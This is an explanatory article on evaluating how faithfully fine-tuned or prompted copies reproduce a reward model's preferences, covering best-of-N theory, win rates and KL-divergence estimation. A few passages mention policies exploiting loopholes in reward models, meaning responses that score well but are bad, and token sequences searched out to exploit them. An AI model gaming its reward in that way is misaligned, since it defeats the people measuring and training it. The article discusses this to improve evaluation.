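# Measuring how faithfully a distilled policy or prompt reproduces a reward model's preferences

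## What it means to copy a reward model's preferences

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how much people would like that response. Developers use these scores to steer language models. They can run the reward model every time the language model answers, or they can copy its preferences once, either into the language model's weights by fine-tuning (further training) or into an instruction placed before every input, and then stop running the reward model. Using the copy takes less compute, but it may differ from the original in ways that don't show up in an average score. Anyone who relies on the copy has to check how faithful it is, and "faithful" has several meanings that can conflict.

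### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons. People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses, A and B, and marks one of them. The usual link between marks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

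P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the annotators' marks. A gap of 0 between two scores gives probabilities of 50/50, a gap of 0.4 gives about 60/40, and a gap of 2 gives about 88/12.

A reward model's preferences depend only on the differences between its scores for responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to every score on a given prompt changes neither the preferences nor the policy (a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt) that best satisfies them. So a score of 3 on a cooking question and a score of 3 on a legal question need not mean the same thing. The gain over the reference model, which is the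 original language model without the added preferences, is more informative than the raw score.

### Ways to use the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which needs no training. It draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. This works well, but Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) note in *BOND* that producing N responses generally takes N times as much compute as producing one. Avoiding that extra compute is the main reason to copy the reward model's preferences. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe fine-tuning as a way to do the search during training, so that a single sample may be enough afterwards. However, a fine-tuned copy needs retraining when the reward model changes, while best-of-N can switch to the new one at once.

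Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to maximize its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that distance. The exact solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score for that response, and rescales the results to add up to one.

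To derive direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues solved the same formula for the score in terms of the policy's probabilities. They substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry model, which lets developers fine-tune directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. To copy a particular reward model this way, developers use that model to pick the preferred response in each pair.

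Developers can also fine-tune on the outputs of best-of-N. Plain imitation of the winning responses tends to spread the copy's probability over everything best-of-N might return, plus some responses it would not. Penalising the copy for responses outside the best-of-N distribution may instead make it drop some good responses altogether. Sessa and colleagues mix the two objectives.

Prompt optimisation is a search for an instruction that makes a model produce responses the reward model scores highly, without changing the model's weights. Sun and van der Schaar observe that the best prompt depends on the model and the query, which puts a single instruction for every input at a disadvantage.

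### The measures, on one invented prompt

Suppose a user asks why their bread came out dense, and only three responses are possible. Response A names the most likely cause and a way to check for it, B lists ten possible causes, and C recommends a bakery. The reward model scores them 2.4, 2.0 and 0, so it favours A over B by 60 to 40 and B over C by 88 to 12. The table compares the reference model with four invented copies.

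| Policy | A | B | C | Pairs in the reward model's order | Mean score | A's share of A and B | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1 of 3 | 1.44 | 14% | 0 |
| Sharp copy | 97% | 2% | 1% | 3 of 3 | 2.37 | 98% | 2.10 |
| Flat copy | 36% | 33% | 31% | 3 of 3 | 1.52 | 52% | 0.27 |
| Exact RLHF solution, β = 0.25 | 45% | 55% | under 0.1% | 2 of 3 | 2.18 | 45% | 0.63 |
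| Matched copy | 57% | 38% | 5% | 3 of 3 | 2.13 | 60% | 0.73 |

KL divergence is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over responses y drawn from the copy, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the copy and the reference model assign to y. Dividing the gain in mean score by the KL divergence gives the reward per unit of KL, which is 1.17 for the RLHF solution and 0.44 for the sharp copy. This ratio compares copies fairly only when their KL divergences are similar, because along the best achievable curve each further unit of KL adds less reward.

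Ranking agreement is the share of response pairs that the copy and the reward model put in the same order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) uses a similar measure, ranking accuracy, which takes human labels as the standard and counts a pair as correct if the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. Most of the tuned models tested in the paper scored below 60%. Length complicates this measure because a response's probability is the product of its word probabilities, so a long response has a low probability even when it is good.

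The implicit reward avoids part of that problem by comparing each response's probability with its probability before training. It equals β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)). For the RLHF solution in the table, it is 0.38 for A, −0.02 for B and −2.02 for C. The gaps are 0.40 and 2.00, exactly as in the reward model, so the copy is perfect by implicit reward. By raw probability, it ranks A and B the wrong way round, because the reference model gave B six times as much probability as A. Chen and colleagues think raw probability matters more in practice, since users receive samples from the policy. That seems right for judging what a copy will write, but the implicit reward is better for judging what the training transferred.

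Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one policy's response to another's, with ties counted as half. If the copy wins on 120 of 200 prompts and ties on 20, its win rate is 65%. The judge can be a person, another language model or the reward model itself, but only using the reward model measures fidelity directly. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) reports both reward-model scores and GPT-4 win rates for summaries written by a small language model, Pythia 2.8B. DPO reached a mean reward-model score of 2.66, against 2.38 for a related method, but GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones in 47.3% of cases, against 49.1% for the other method's. The difference in win rate is not much larger than the variation between training runs, but DPO's clear lead in score did not give it a higher win rate with GPT-4.

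The reward quantile of a response is the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. B's quantile is 0.9, since the reference model writes B or C 90% of the time. Unlike raw scores, quantiles are on the same scale for every prompt.

Coverage is how closely the copy follows the reward model on every kind of input, including rare kinds. Suppose 990 of 1,000 prompts are ordinary and 10 ask about drug doses. If ranking agreement is 95% on the ordinary prompts and 50% (chance level) on the dose prompts, the average is 94.6%. The dose prompts are tail inputs, which are so rare that they barely affect the average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead averages over a stated worst fraction of cases, and for the worst 1% of these prompts it is 50%.

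Training alone can create such gaps. Dai and Du describe a common recipe of sampling a fixed number of responses per prompt, keeping those that pass a check, and fine-tuning on the pool. Prompts contribute few responses to the pool if the reference model rarely passes on them, and none if it never does.

### Three meanings of a faithful copy

A copy can be faithful to a reward model in three senses. It can rank responses in the same order, produce responses the reward model scores highly, or reproduce the strength of each preference, so that a 60/40 preference stays 60/40.

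The flat copy in the table ranks the options perfectly but hardly improves on the reference model's mean score, because it still sends almost a third of users to a bakery. The RLHF solution scores well but ranks one pair in the wrong order. The sharp copy has the right order and the highest score, but it turns a mild preference for A into near-certainty. Only the matched copy preserves the strengths of the preferences, and its mean score is lower than that of the sharp copy or the RLHF solution.

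Which meaning matters depends on how the copy will be used. For a service that shows each user one answer, high scores may be enough. The strength of the preferences matters when it is important to know what proportion of people prefer each option. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain would need a different menu if customers were split 90/10 than if they were split 20/80.

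Standard methods do not aim at strength. For a policy that solves the RLHF or DPO problem perfectly, Chen and colleagues derive this relation:

odds of A over B in the copy = odds in the reference model × (odds in the preferences)^(1/β)

In the bread example, the reference odds of A to B are 1 to 6 and the preference odds are 3 to 2. With β = 1, the copy's odds are 1 to 4, so a 60/40 preference for A becomes 20/80. With β = 0.1, the odds are nearly 10 to 1, or about 91/9. A β near 0.18 would keep A and B at 60/40, but keeping B and C at 88/12 would require a β of about 1.5, and a training run uses only one β. As β approaches zero, the choice between any two responses becomes all-or-nothing. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also notes this limit.

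Xiao and colleagues show that this distortion remains even when the reward model represents human preferences exactly, and that in extreme cases minority preferences vanish. The cause is the KL penalty, which pulls the copy towards the reference model. They replace the penalty with a term that rewards variety, and the ideal solution then gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, as the matched copy does. They measure the result with a "preference matching divergence", the KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution that the reward model's scores imply. Their method lowered it from 2.23 to 1.57 for the open language model Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, another open model, though both remained some way from a match.

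*Beyond RLHF* uses a different method, preference distillation, to copy the strength of preferences. For each pair of responses, the reward model's scores give a probability such as 60/40, and training pushes the copy's own probability for the pair towards it. An older method, REBEL, fits differences in score instead. Matching strength still depends on a convention, because preference distillation raises the copy's probabilities to a power γ, usually below 1, before comparing them. With γ = 0.5, a copy that perfectly matches a 60/40 preference for A over B by this measure writes A rather than B in 69% of cases.

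The reward model's preference probabilities also depend on a choice of scale. *MixDPO* (2026) writes the preference probability as σ(β × score gap), where a larger β means more decisive choices (the opposite of its effect in RLHF). A score gap of 0.4 means a 60/40 preference if β is 1 and 88/12 if it is 5. Testing whether a copy reproduces the strength of the reward model's preferences therefore requires fixing the scale first, though testing only their order does not.

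Sessa and colleagues point out that best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, not on how strongly it prefers one to another. If A's score rises from 2.4 to 24 and the ranking stays the same, best-of-N returns A exactly as often as before, even though the preference for A over B has gone from mild to overwhelming. A faithful copy of best-of-N therefore reproduces the reward model's ranking, with N determining how strongly it favors higher-ranked responses. The exact best-of-N distribution has a closed form, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses to bound its KL divergence and win rate.

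### Fidelity and accuracy

None of these tests measures whether the reward model is right, so a less faithful copy can be the better model. If the reward model scores a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one, a perfect copy will give the confident wrong answer. Suppose a reward model agrees with people on 75% of pairs and a copy agrees with the reward model on 90%. The copy could then agree with people on anywhere from 65% of pairs, if it departs from the reward model only where the reward model was right, to 85%, if it departs only where the reward model was wrong.

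Developers sometimes accept lower fidelity because a reward model has loopholes, and a policy trained hard against it may find bad responses that score well. The KL penalty distorts the strength of preferences, but Dai and Du note that its weight limits how far a policy can exploit an inaccurate reward model.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) drew the same distinction earlier for distillation in general, where a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". It separated fidelity, how well the student matches the teacher's predictions, from generalisation, how well the student predicts new data. Its main measure of fidelity was the share of inputs on which student and teacher predict the same label. Agreement passed 99% with a small network and images of handwritten digits. With larger networks and CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100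 classes, the best of many training recipes reached about 86%. Some students predicted new data better than a teacher of identical design, which was possible only because they had not copied it exactly.

Students with the same architecture as the teacher also fell short, in some experiments even on the images they had trained on, so lack of capacity does not explain the shortfall. In one such case, the student matched its teacher almost completely when it started from weights close to the teacher's, but the optimiser did not find that solution from a random start.

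Two good classifiers often agree simply because both are often right. To control for this, Stanton and colleagues also trained students on a second, independent teacher by the same procedure, and found that these students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. A similar control would be useful here, using a copy of a different reward model. If that copy agrees with the first reward model almost as often as that model's own copy does, most of the agreement comes from easy pairs and is weak evidence of copying.

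*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein et al., 2025) varied how much data the student saw and compared each student with one trained on ordinary labels. Distillation helped most when data was scarce, raising accuracy on CIFAR-100 by up to about 25 percentage points. The students that gained most were those whose agreement with the teacher had risen most, though agreement never reached 100%. Fidelity therefore probably accounts for more of the benefit than the 2021 results suggested, although this is a correlation. These percentages should not be applied to reward models, because a classifier's teacher supplies a full distribution over a fixed list of labels, whereas a reward model only scores the responses it is given.

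## Theory of the scores a perfect copy would reach

Best-of-N sampling is a useful standard for judging a copy because a perfect copy's score follows from a short calculation that needs little more than the reward quantile.

### The best-of-N distribution

Best-of-N returns a response scoring no higher than y only when all N draws score no higher than y. If y has quantile q, one draw does this with probability q and all N do it with probability q^N. Subtracting the probability that all N draws score strictly lower leaves the probability of y itself:

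P(best-of-N returns y) = q(y)^N − q₋(y)^N

Here q₋(y) is the share of reference responses that score strictly lower than y. This formula, from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, assumes that no two responses have the same score.

The paper's three-response example uses the same probabilities as the bread prompt. The reference model writes C (the bakery) 30% of the time, B 60% and A 10%, so their quantiles are 0.3, 0.9 and 1. Best-of-4 returns C with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.008, B with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 0.648, and A with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. The bakery almost disappears, but B is still the usual answer because four draws contain an A only about a third of the time. A model that always wrote A would score higher than best-of-4 but copy it poorly.

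### KL divergence and win rate of best-of-N

Most prompts have very many possible responses, each with a tiny probability, so the quantiles of the reference model's responses are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-N is then like drawing N uniform random numbers in that range and keeping the largest. The density of best-of-N at quantile q is N × q^(N−1), while the reference model's density is 1 everywhere.

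The win rate over the reference model is the average quantile, which is N/(N+1). We can derive this more quickly by grouping the N candidates with one opposing response from the reference model. Each of the N+1 responses is equally likely to score highest, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(N+1).

The KL divergence is the average of log(N × q^(N−1)), which equals log N plus (N−1) times the average of log q. When q is the largest of N random numbers, the average of log q is −1/N, so the KL divergence is log N − (N−1)/N, using natural logarithms.

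| N | KL divergence | Win rate | Gain in mean score (normally distributed scores) | Gain per unit of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.62 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 1.77 | 0.96 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.98 | 2.34 | 0.74 |

The gains are in standard deviations of the reference model's scores. For normally distributed scores, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper bound of √(2 log N) standard deviations on the gain, which best-of-N approaches as N grows. Going from 4 draws to 64 takes 16 times as much compute and multiplies the gain by 2.3.

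### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Many papers used log N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* disproves this with a model that has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the better response with probability 1 − 1/2^N. That is at most double the response's original probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 3.17 at N = 64 and keeps growing with N. The win rate against the reference model tends to 0.75 rather than 1, because the reference model also gives the better response half the time and ties count as half a win.

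The bread prompt is a milder case. At N = 4 the exact KL divergence is 0.008 × log(0.008/0.3) + 0.648 × log(0.648/0.6) + 0.344 × log(0.344/0.1), or about 0.445, against 0.64 from the formula. For the win rate, each response needs a "calibrated reward", which is its chance of beating a random reference response with ties counted as half. That is the midpoint between q₋ and q: 0.15 for C, 0.60 for B and 0.95 for A. Weighting these by the best-of-4 probabilities gives a win rate of about 0.717, against 0.80 from the formula. (The paper prints calibrated rewards of 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95 for this example. They don't follow from its own definition, and with them the reference model would have a win rate of 63.5% against itself.)

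The true KL divergence is at most the value the formula gives. Each response covers an interval of quantiles (B's runs from 0.3 to 0.9), so knowing which response came out gives less information than knowing the exact quantile, and discarding information never increases KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this principle to prove the bound in general, including for reward models that give different responses the same score. The formula is exact when there are infinitely many responses, their scores vary continuously and each score belongs to only one response.

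How much this matters depends on the prompt. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N−1)δ. With N = 16 and δ at one in a million, this bound is about 0.0005. But when the open model Gemma 9B was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was clearly too high even with N around 20. Overestimating the KL divergence makes best-of-N look less efficient than it is, so comparing a trained copy with the formula sets too low a standard on prompts with short, predictable answers.

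*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* offers a better estimate, which uses the probability ε that the reference model gives to the response best-of-N returned:

(1−ε)^N × [log N + (N−1) log(1−ε) − (N−1)/N] + [1 − (1−ε)^N] × log([1 − (1−ε)^N]/ε)

On the bread prompt with N = 4, this averages 0.49, much closer to the true 0.445 than the formula's 0.64. The paper conjectures that the average is never below the true value. This is unproven, but tens of thousands of random numerical trials turned up no exception.

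In another of its examples, the best of five responses has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The KL divergence levels off early and stays flat until N approaches 10,000, when best-of-N begins to return the best response. A perfect copy of best-of-16 would almost never write that response, however highly the reward model scored it. A policy can therefore match best-of-N faithfully without reproducing the reward model's preferences if the reference model rarely writes what the reward model prefers.

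### The highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence

Knowing that best-of-16 wins 94% of the time at a KL divergence of 1.84 does not settle whether some other policy could win more often with the same KL divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, solved this problem. The best policy is the exact RLHF solution with quantiles in place of scores. Its weight for each response is e^(cq), where q is the response's quantile and c sets how far the policy moves. Its two coordinates are

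win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c

KL divergence = c × win rate − log((e^c − 1)/c)

Varying c traces a curve, and best-of-N lies almost on it. The largest gap is at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of the time and the best possible policy wins 67.6%. At N = 4 the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%, and at N = 16 they differ by about 0.01 percentage points.

Best-of-N and the optimal policy weight responses in nearly the same way. Best-of-N multiplies probabilities by a constant times q^(N−1), which equals e^((N−1) log q). When q is close to 1, log q is close to q − 1, so this weight is nearly proportional to e^((N−1)q), the optimal weight with c = N − 1. The approximation is poor for responses at low quantiles, but both policies give those responses almost no probability when N is large.

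A policy trained by RLHF has a slightly different target because it maximizes the mean score rather than the win rate. On the bread prompt, the exact RLHF solution with a KL divergence of 0.445 (β of about 0.38) writes A 32% of the time, B 68% and C 0.2%. Its mean score is slightly higher than best-of-4's (2.124 against 2.121), and its win rate is slightly lower (71.1% against 71.7%).

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, worked out when best-of-N and the RLHF solution coincide. For single-step outputs with continuous scores, they are identical only if the scores have a maximum and the share of responses scoring below any given level shrinks exponentially as the level drops. For long outputs, the KL divergence between them, divided by length, tends to zero as length grows. That result assumes that each step of the output depends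 only on a fixed stretch of recent text, that the reward is a sum over neighbouring steps, and that N grows exponentially with length. Because the result is per step, the two distributions over long responses could still differ noticeably. Anyone testing a copy should therefore decide beforehand which of the two it is meant to reproduce.

### Reading a copy against the curve

To place a copy on the graph, a tester samples a response from the copy and one from the reference model for each test prompt, has the reward model compare them, and estimates the copy's KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the copy wins 90% of the time and has a KL divergence of 3. The highest possible win rate at that KL divergence is about 98%. Best-of-9 also wins 90% of the time, but with a KL divergence of only 1.31, so more than half of the copy's KL divergence has brought no wins. That portion may come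 from changes in the length or style of its responses, or from settling on one phrasing among many that score equally well.

No policy can lie above the curve on a single prompt. The same is true of averages over prompts, because the curve is concave. A measured point above the curve therefore indicates an error in one of the two estimates.

A point below the curve is harder to interpret because prompts with few likely answers have a lower maximum win rate. At a KL divergence of 0.445, the maximum on the general curve is 76%, but no policy can exceed 72.4% on the bread prompt. The safest comparison is to run best-of-N on the same test prompts at several values of N and see which values the copy falls between.

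The next table lists the invented copies from the previous section, along with best-of-4 and a second RLHF solution. For each, it gives the highest win rate that any policy with the same KL divergence could reach on the bread prompt.

| Policy | KL divergence | Win rate | Highest possible win rate | Gain in mean score per unit of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact RLHF solution, β = 1 | 0.21 | 64.3% | 65.7% | 2.55 |
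| Flat copy | 0.27 | 58.7% | 67.8% | 0.31 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.45 | 71.7% | 72.4% | 1.53 |
| Exact RLHF solution, β = 0.25 | 0.63 | 75.8% | 76.4% | 1.17 |
| Matched copy | 0.73 | 77.7% | 78.2% | 0.94 |
| Sharp copy | 2.10 | 93.5% | 93.9% | 0.44 |

The last column shows why a single ratio of reward to KL divergence is a bad summary. Each RLHF solution has the highest mean score possible at its KL divergence, so neither is less efficient, yet one ratio is more than twice the other. The sharp and flat copies also have similar ratios, although the sharp copy's win rate is within half a percentage point of the best possible and the flat copy's is nine points below it.

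Mroueh proves that the gain in mean score is at most σ√(2 × KL) if the reference model's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Doubling the KL divergence therefore raises the maximum gain by only 41%, whatever the training algorithm. As a result, the largest possible ratio of gain to KL divergence is highest for copies that have barely moved from the reference model, which makes the ratio a poor way to compare copies that have moved by different amounts. Comparing two copies at the same KL divergence avoids this problem. If their KL divergences differ, training each with several penalty strengths gives two curves of gain against KL divergence to compare.

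Another weakness of mean score is that it depends on the scale of the reward model. Raising A's score from 2.4 to 24, as in the previous section, increases the mean score of best-of-4 from 2.12 to 9.55 but leaves its win rate at 71.7%. Gui and colleagues prefer win rate because judgements of which response is better determine the order of the scores but not their scale, and any rescaling that keeps the order leaves the win rate unchanged.

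The same property means that win rate does not measure the strength of preferences. A narrow win counts as much as a wide one, and Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong measure when scores have an absolute meaning. This is why the matched copy, the sharp copy and best-of-4 in the table are all within one percentage point of the highest possible win rate, even though only the matched copy keeps the reward model's 60/40 preference for A over B. Best-of-4 turns it into 35/65. A position near the curve is evidence that a copy follows the reward model's ranking efficiently, but it does not show whether mild preferences have stayed mild.

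### Estimating KL divergence from samples

A comparison at equal KL divergence is only as good as the estimate of KL divergence. The exact value is a sum over every possible response, far too many to list, so testers work from samples. The plain estimator draws responses from the copy, takes the log ratio of the copy's probability to the reference model's for each one, and averages these. (For a prompted copy, the instruction goes in when computing the first probability and stays out for the second.)

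This average is correct in the long run but noisy. The flat copy has a KL divergence of 0.27, and a single draw from it gives 1.28, −0.60 or 0.03, depending on whether the response is A, B or C. The standard deviation of one draw is 0.80, about three times the KL divergence. Averaging about 100 draws reduces it to 0.08. A small sample can give a negative estimate, although KL divergence is never negative.

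*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces the noise with Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard technique that replaces a random quantity with its average wherever that average can be computed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. The plain estimator uses only the token that the copy chose. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions at each position and adds these values up along the response, so the only remaining randomness is in the preceding text. The resulting estimate is never negative, and it needs little extra compute because the models produce these probabilities anyway.

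The estimators were tested on GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews. The test used 512 prompts, with 4,000 responses drawn for each. With one response per prompt, both estimators averaged 6.76, but the standard deviation was 0.16 for the plain estimator and 0.11 for the new one. The new estimator therefore has about half the variance and needs about half as many samples for the same precision.

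A popular alternative, proposed by John Schulman in 2020, did much worse. It adds to each term the ratio of the reference model's probability to the copy's, minus one. In theory this addition averages zero, and it prevents negative values. In the test it gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The ratio becomes enormous for responses that the reference model writes often and the copy hardly ever writes, in this case negative reviews. Successful fine-tuning produces many such responses, so this estimator is least reliable for copies that have moved far from the reference model.

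Amini and colleagues also claimed to prove that their estimator never has more variance than the plain one. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with very short strings. Averaging makes the term at each position less noisy, but it can also remove errors at different positions that would have cancelled out. Mixing the two estimators in a proportion fitted to the data restores the guarantee. This correction changes little in practice, since Amini and colleagues' estimator had lower variance than the plain one even without mixing in every configuration that Re and colleagues tested.

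The benefit is less clear in training, where developers use these estimates to compute the KL penalty. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each estimator and found that 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence were trained with their estimator. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports no measurable gain from it in a different training setup. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) points out that a penalty that differentiates the plain log ratio directly has no effect on average, because the gradient of the log ratio averages zero over samples from the policy. This problem affects training but not measurement.

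Even a precise estimate of KL divergence can miss changes that readers would notice. Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length among their trained models that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. Any comparison that reports KL divergence should also report average length, which is easy to measure.

### Flawed reward models and extreme scores

Everything so far takes the reward model as the standard. But a perfect copy of best-of-N also reproduces the effects of the reward model's mistakes. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, bound the harm from these mistakes. They assume that a true reward exists and that the reward model disagrees with it on a small share ε of pairs drawn from the reference model, and they measure the win rate under the true reward.

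Best-of-N can make any response at most N times as likely as it was in the reference model. Errors that affect a share ε of ordinary pairs can therefore affect up to N × ε of the comparisons that decide best-of-N's win rate. If ε is 1%, the limit is 4% at N = 4 and 64% at N = 64. A smaller N lowers this limit but misses more of the good responses that the reference model seldom writes. Sriraman and Block prove that when N is chosen to balance these two effects, no other way of selecting among samples beats best-of-N by more than a logarithmic factor. Earlier theory found best-of-N suboptimal, but it measured the mean true reward and assumed a small squared error in the scores.

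They also propose a variant that draws N responses and returns a random one from the top 1/M, with M fixed, so that it does not get worse as N grows. When the reward model judges the wins, choosing at random from the top tenth gives a win rate of 95% at a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.30, whereas best-of-19 reaches the same win rate at 2.00. Even a perfect copy of the safer rule would therefore fall visibly below the curve.

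Mroueh's limit on the mean score fails when the scores have heavy tails. Suppose the reference model's chance of scoring above t is e^(−√t), and a copy behaves like the reference model 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives a response scoring above 10,000. The copy's KL divergence is only about 0.09, because KL divergence is an average over its responses and only 0.1% of them are unusual. But its mean score rises by about 10, which is more than two standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, the same divergence would allow a rise of less than half a standard deviation. The copy's win rate against the reference model is only 50.05%, because the two behave the same way 99.9% of the time.

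With such heavy tails, the mean score can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays arbitrarily small. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that best-of-N is safer. They assume that the chance of a score above t falls at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some constant K, where θ = 2 corresponds to a normal distribution and θ below 1 to heavy tails. The gain from best-of-N then grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). For θ = 0.5, this bound grows as the square of log N, which is fast but finite for any given N.

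It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They had to create heavy tails for their experiments by transforming the scores or searching for token sequences that exploit the reward model. A tester can guard against the problem by looking at the highest scores individually and reporting the win rate alongside the mean.

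Soft best-of-N is a compromise between best-of-N and RLHF. It draws N responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, so higher-scoring responses are more likely, but not certain, to be picked. As N grows, its distribution approaches the exact RLHF solution. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) includes a bound of log(1 + C/N) on the KL divergence between the two, where C depends on the prompt, the reward model and β. Nobody can sample directly from the RLHF solution, so soft best-of-N is a practical stand-in for it and a second baseline for a copy trained by RLHF.

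*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that soft best-of-N never moves further from the reference model, in KL divergence, than the exact RLHF solution with the same β. It also gives an upper limit on soft best-of-N's KL divergence that a tester can estimate from the scores alone. The tester computes the selection probabilities for each batch of N responses, subtracts their entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread) from log N, and averages the results over many batches. This average exceeds the RLHF solution's KL divergence by at most log 2, about 0.69, and a numerical search suggested that the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15. An earlier bound required scores within a known range and could be far too high, because it ignored how often the reference model writes high-scoring responses. The new bound requires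 only that the RLHF solution exists and has a finite KL divergence.

### What the theory leaves out

These results describe a target distribution and the scores it would reach, and none of them involves training. A fine-tuned network may fail to learn that distribution, and a single instruction may be unable to produce it. Experiments are needed to show whether trained approximations to best-of-N come close.

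The theory also applies to one prompt at a time, while testers nearly always report averages. Of the 1,000 prompts in the previous section, 10 ask about drug doses. If a copy behaves exactly like the reference model on those 10 and reproduces best-of-4 perfectly on the other 990, its average win rate is 79.7% instead of 80%, and its average KL divergence is 0.630 instead of 0.636. It lies about 0.6 percentage points below the curve, compared with 0.4 for a perfect copy. A test on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is too large to distinguish the two copies.

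## Experiments that copy best-of-N sampling into a model's weights

The formulas in the previous section describe a perfect copy, which a trained network may fail to match. Since 2024, several research groups have fine-tuned models to match the output of best-of-N sampling with a single sample, and nearly all report good results. How much those results reveal about fidelity depends on what each model was compared with.

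### Three opponents for a copy

The reference model is the easiest baseline to beat. Beating it shows that training moved the copy in the right direction, and a perfect copy of best-of-8 should do so 88.9% of the time. An RLHF model is harder to beat, and comparing the copy with one helps developers choose between training methods. But an RLHF model's strength depends on its KL penalty and how carefully it was tuned, so it is not a fixed standard. A copy may also beat it simply by moving further from the reference model. Only a comparison with best-of-N itself tests whether the copy matches best-of-N.

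To compute a direct win rate against best-of-N, a tester draws one response from the copy and N from the reference model for each test prompt, then scores them all with the reward model. The copy wins if its response scores higher than the best of the N, and a tie counts as half a win. A perfect copy has an expected win rate of exactly 50%, because both responses come from the same distribution. This holds even on prompts with few possible answers, where the usual formula for the win rate against the reference model fails. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points.

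Parity with best-of-N is limited evidence that a copy is faithful, because very different copies can have the same win rate. A response at quantile q beats all N draws with probability q^N, so the win rate is the average of q^N over the copy's responses. The three invented copies below all tie with best-of-4.

| Copy | Win rate against the reference model | Against best-of-4 | Against best-of-16 |
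|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of best-of-4 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Always writes a response at quantile 0.84 | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Writes the best possible response 37.5% of the time, otherwise acts like the reference model | 69% | 50% | 41% |

A perfect copy of best-of-N beats best-of-M with probability N/(N+M) when scores vary continuously. Repeating the test at several values of M therefore distinguishes the other two copies from a perfect one, and requires only extra samples from the reference model.

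If the reward model that selects the responses also judges them, best-of-8 beats the reference model 88.9% of the time even when the scores are random numbers, so this win rate is not evidence of quality. Using the same reward model as judge is right for measuring fidelity, but a win rate above 50% against best-of-N is not a sign of a better copy. The copy may have found responses that the reward model overrates and the reference model almost never writes. A second reward model can catch some of these, but its scores reflect both copying errors and disagreements between the two reward models, so it has to score best-of-N as well.

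### Training towards the best-of-N distribution

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, trained a copy to minimise its KL divergence from the best-of-N distribution. (Three of the four authors also wrote the paper on estimating KL divergence discussed in the previous section.) Apart from a small correction, this means maximising

(N − 1) × (average of log q) − (KL divergence from the reference model)

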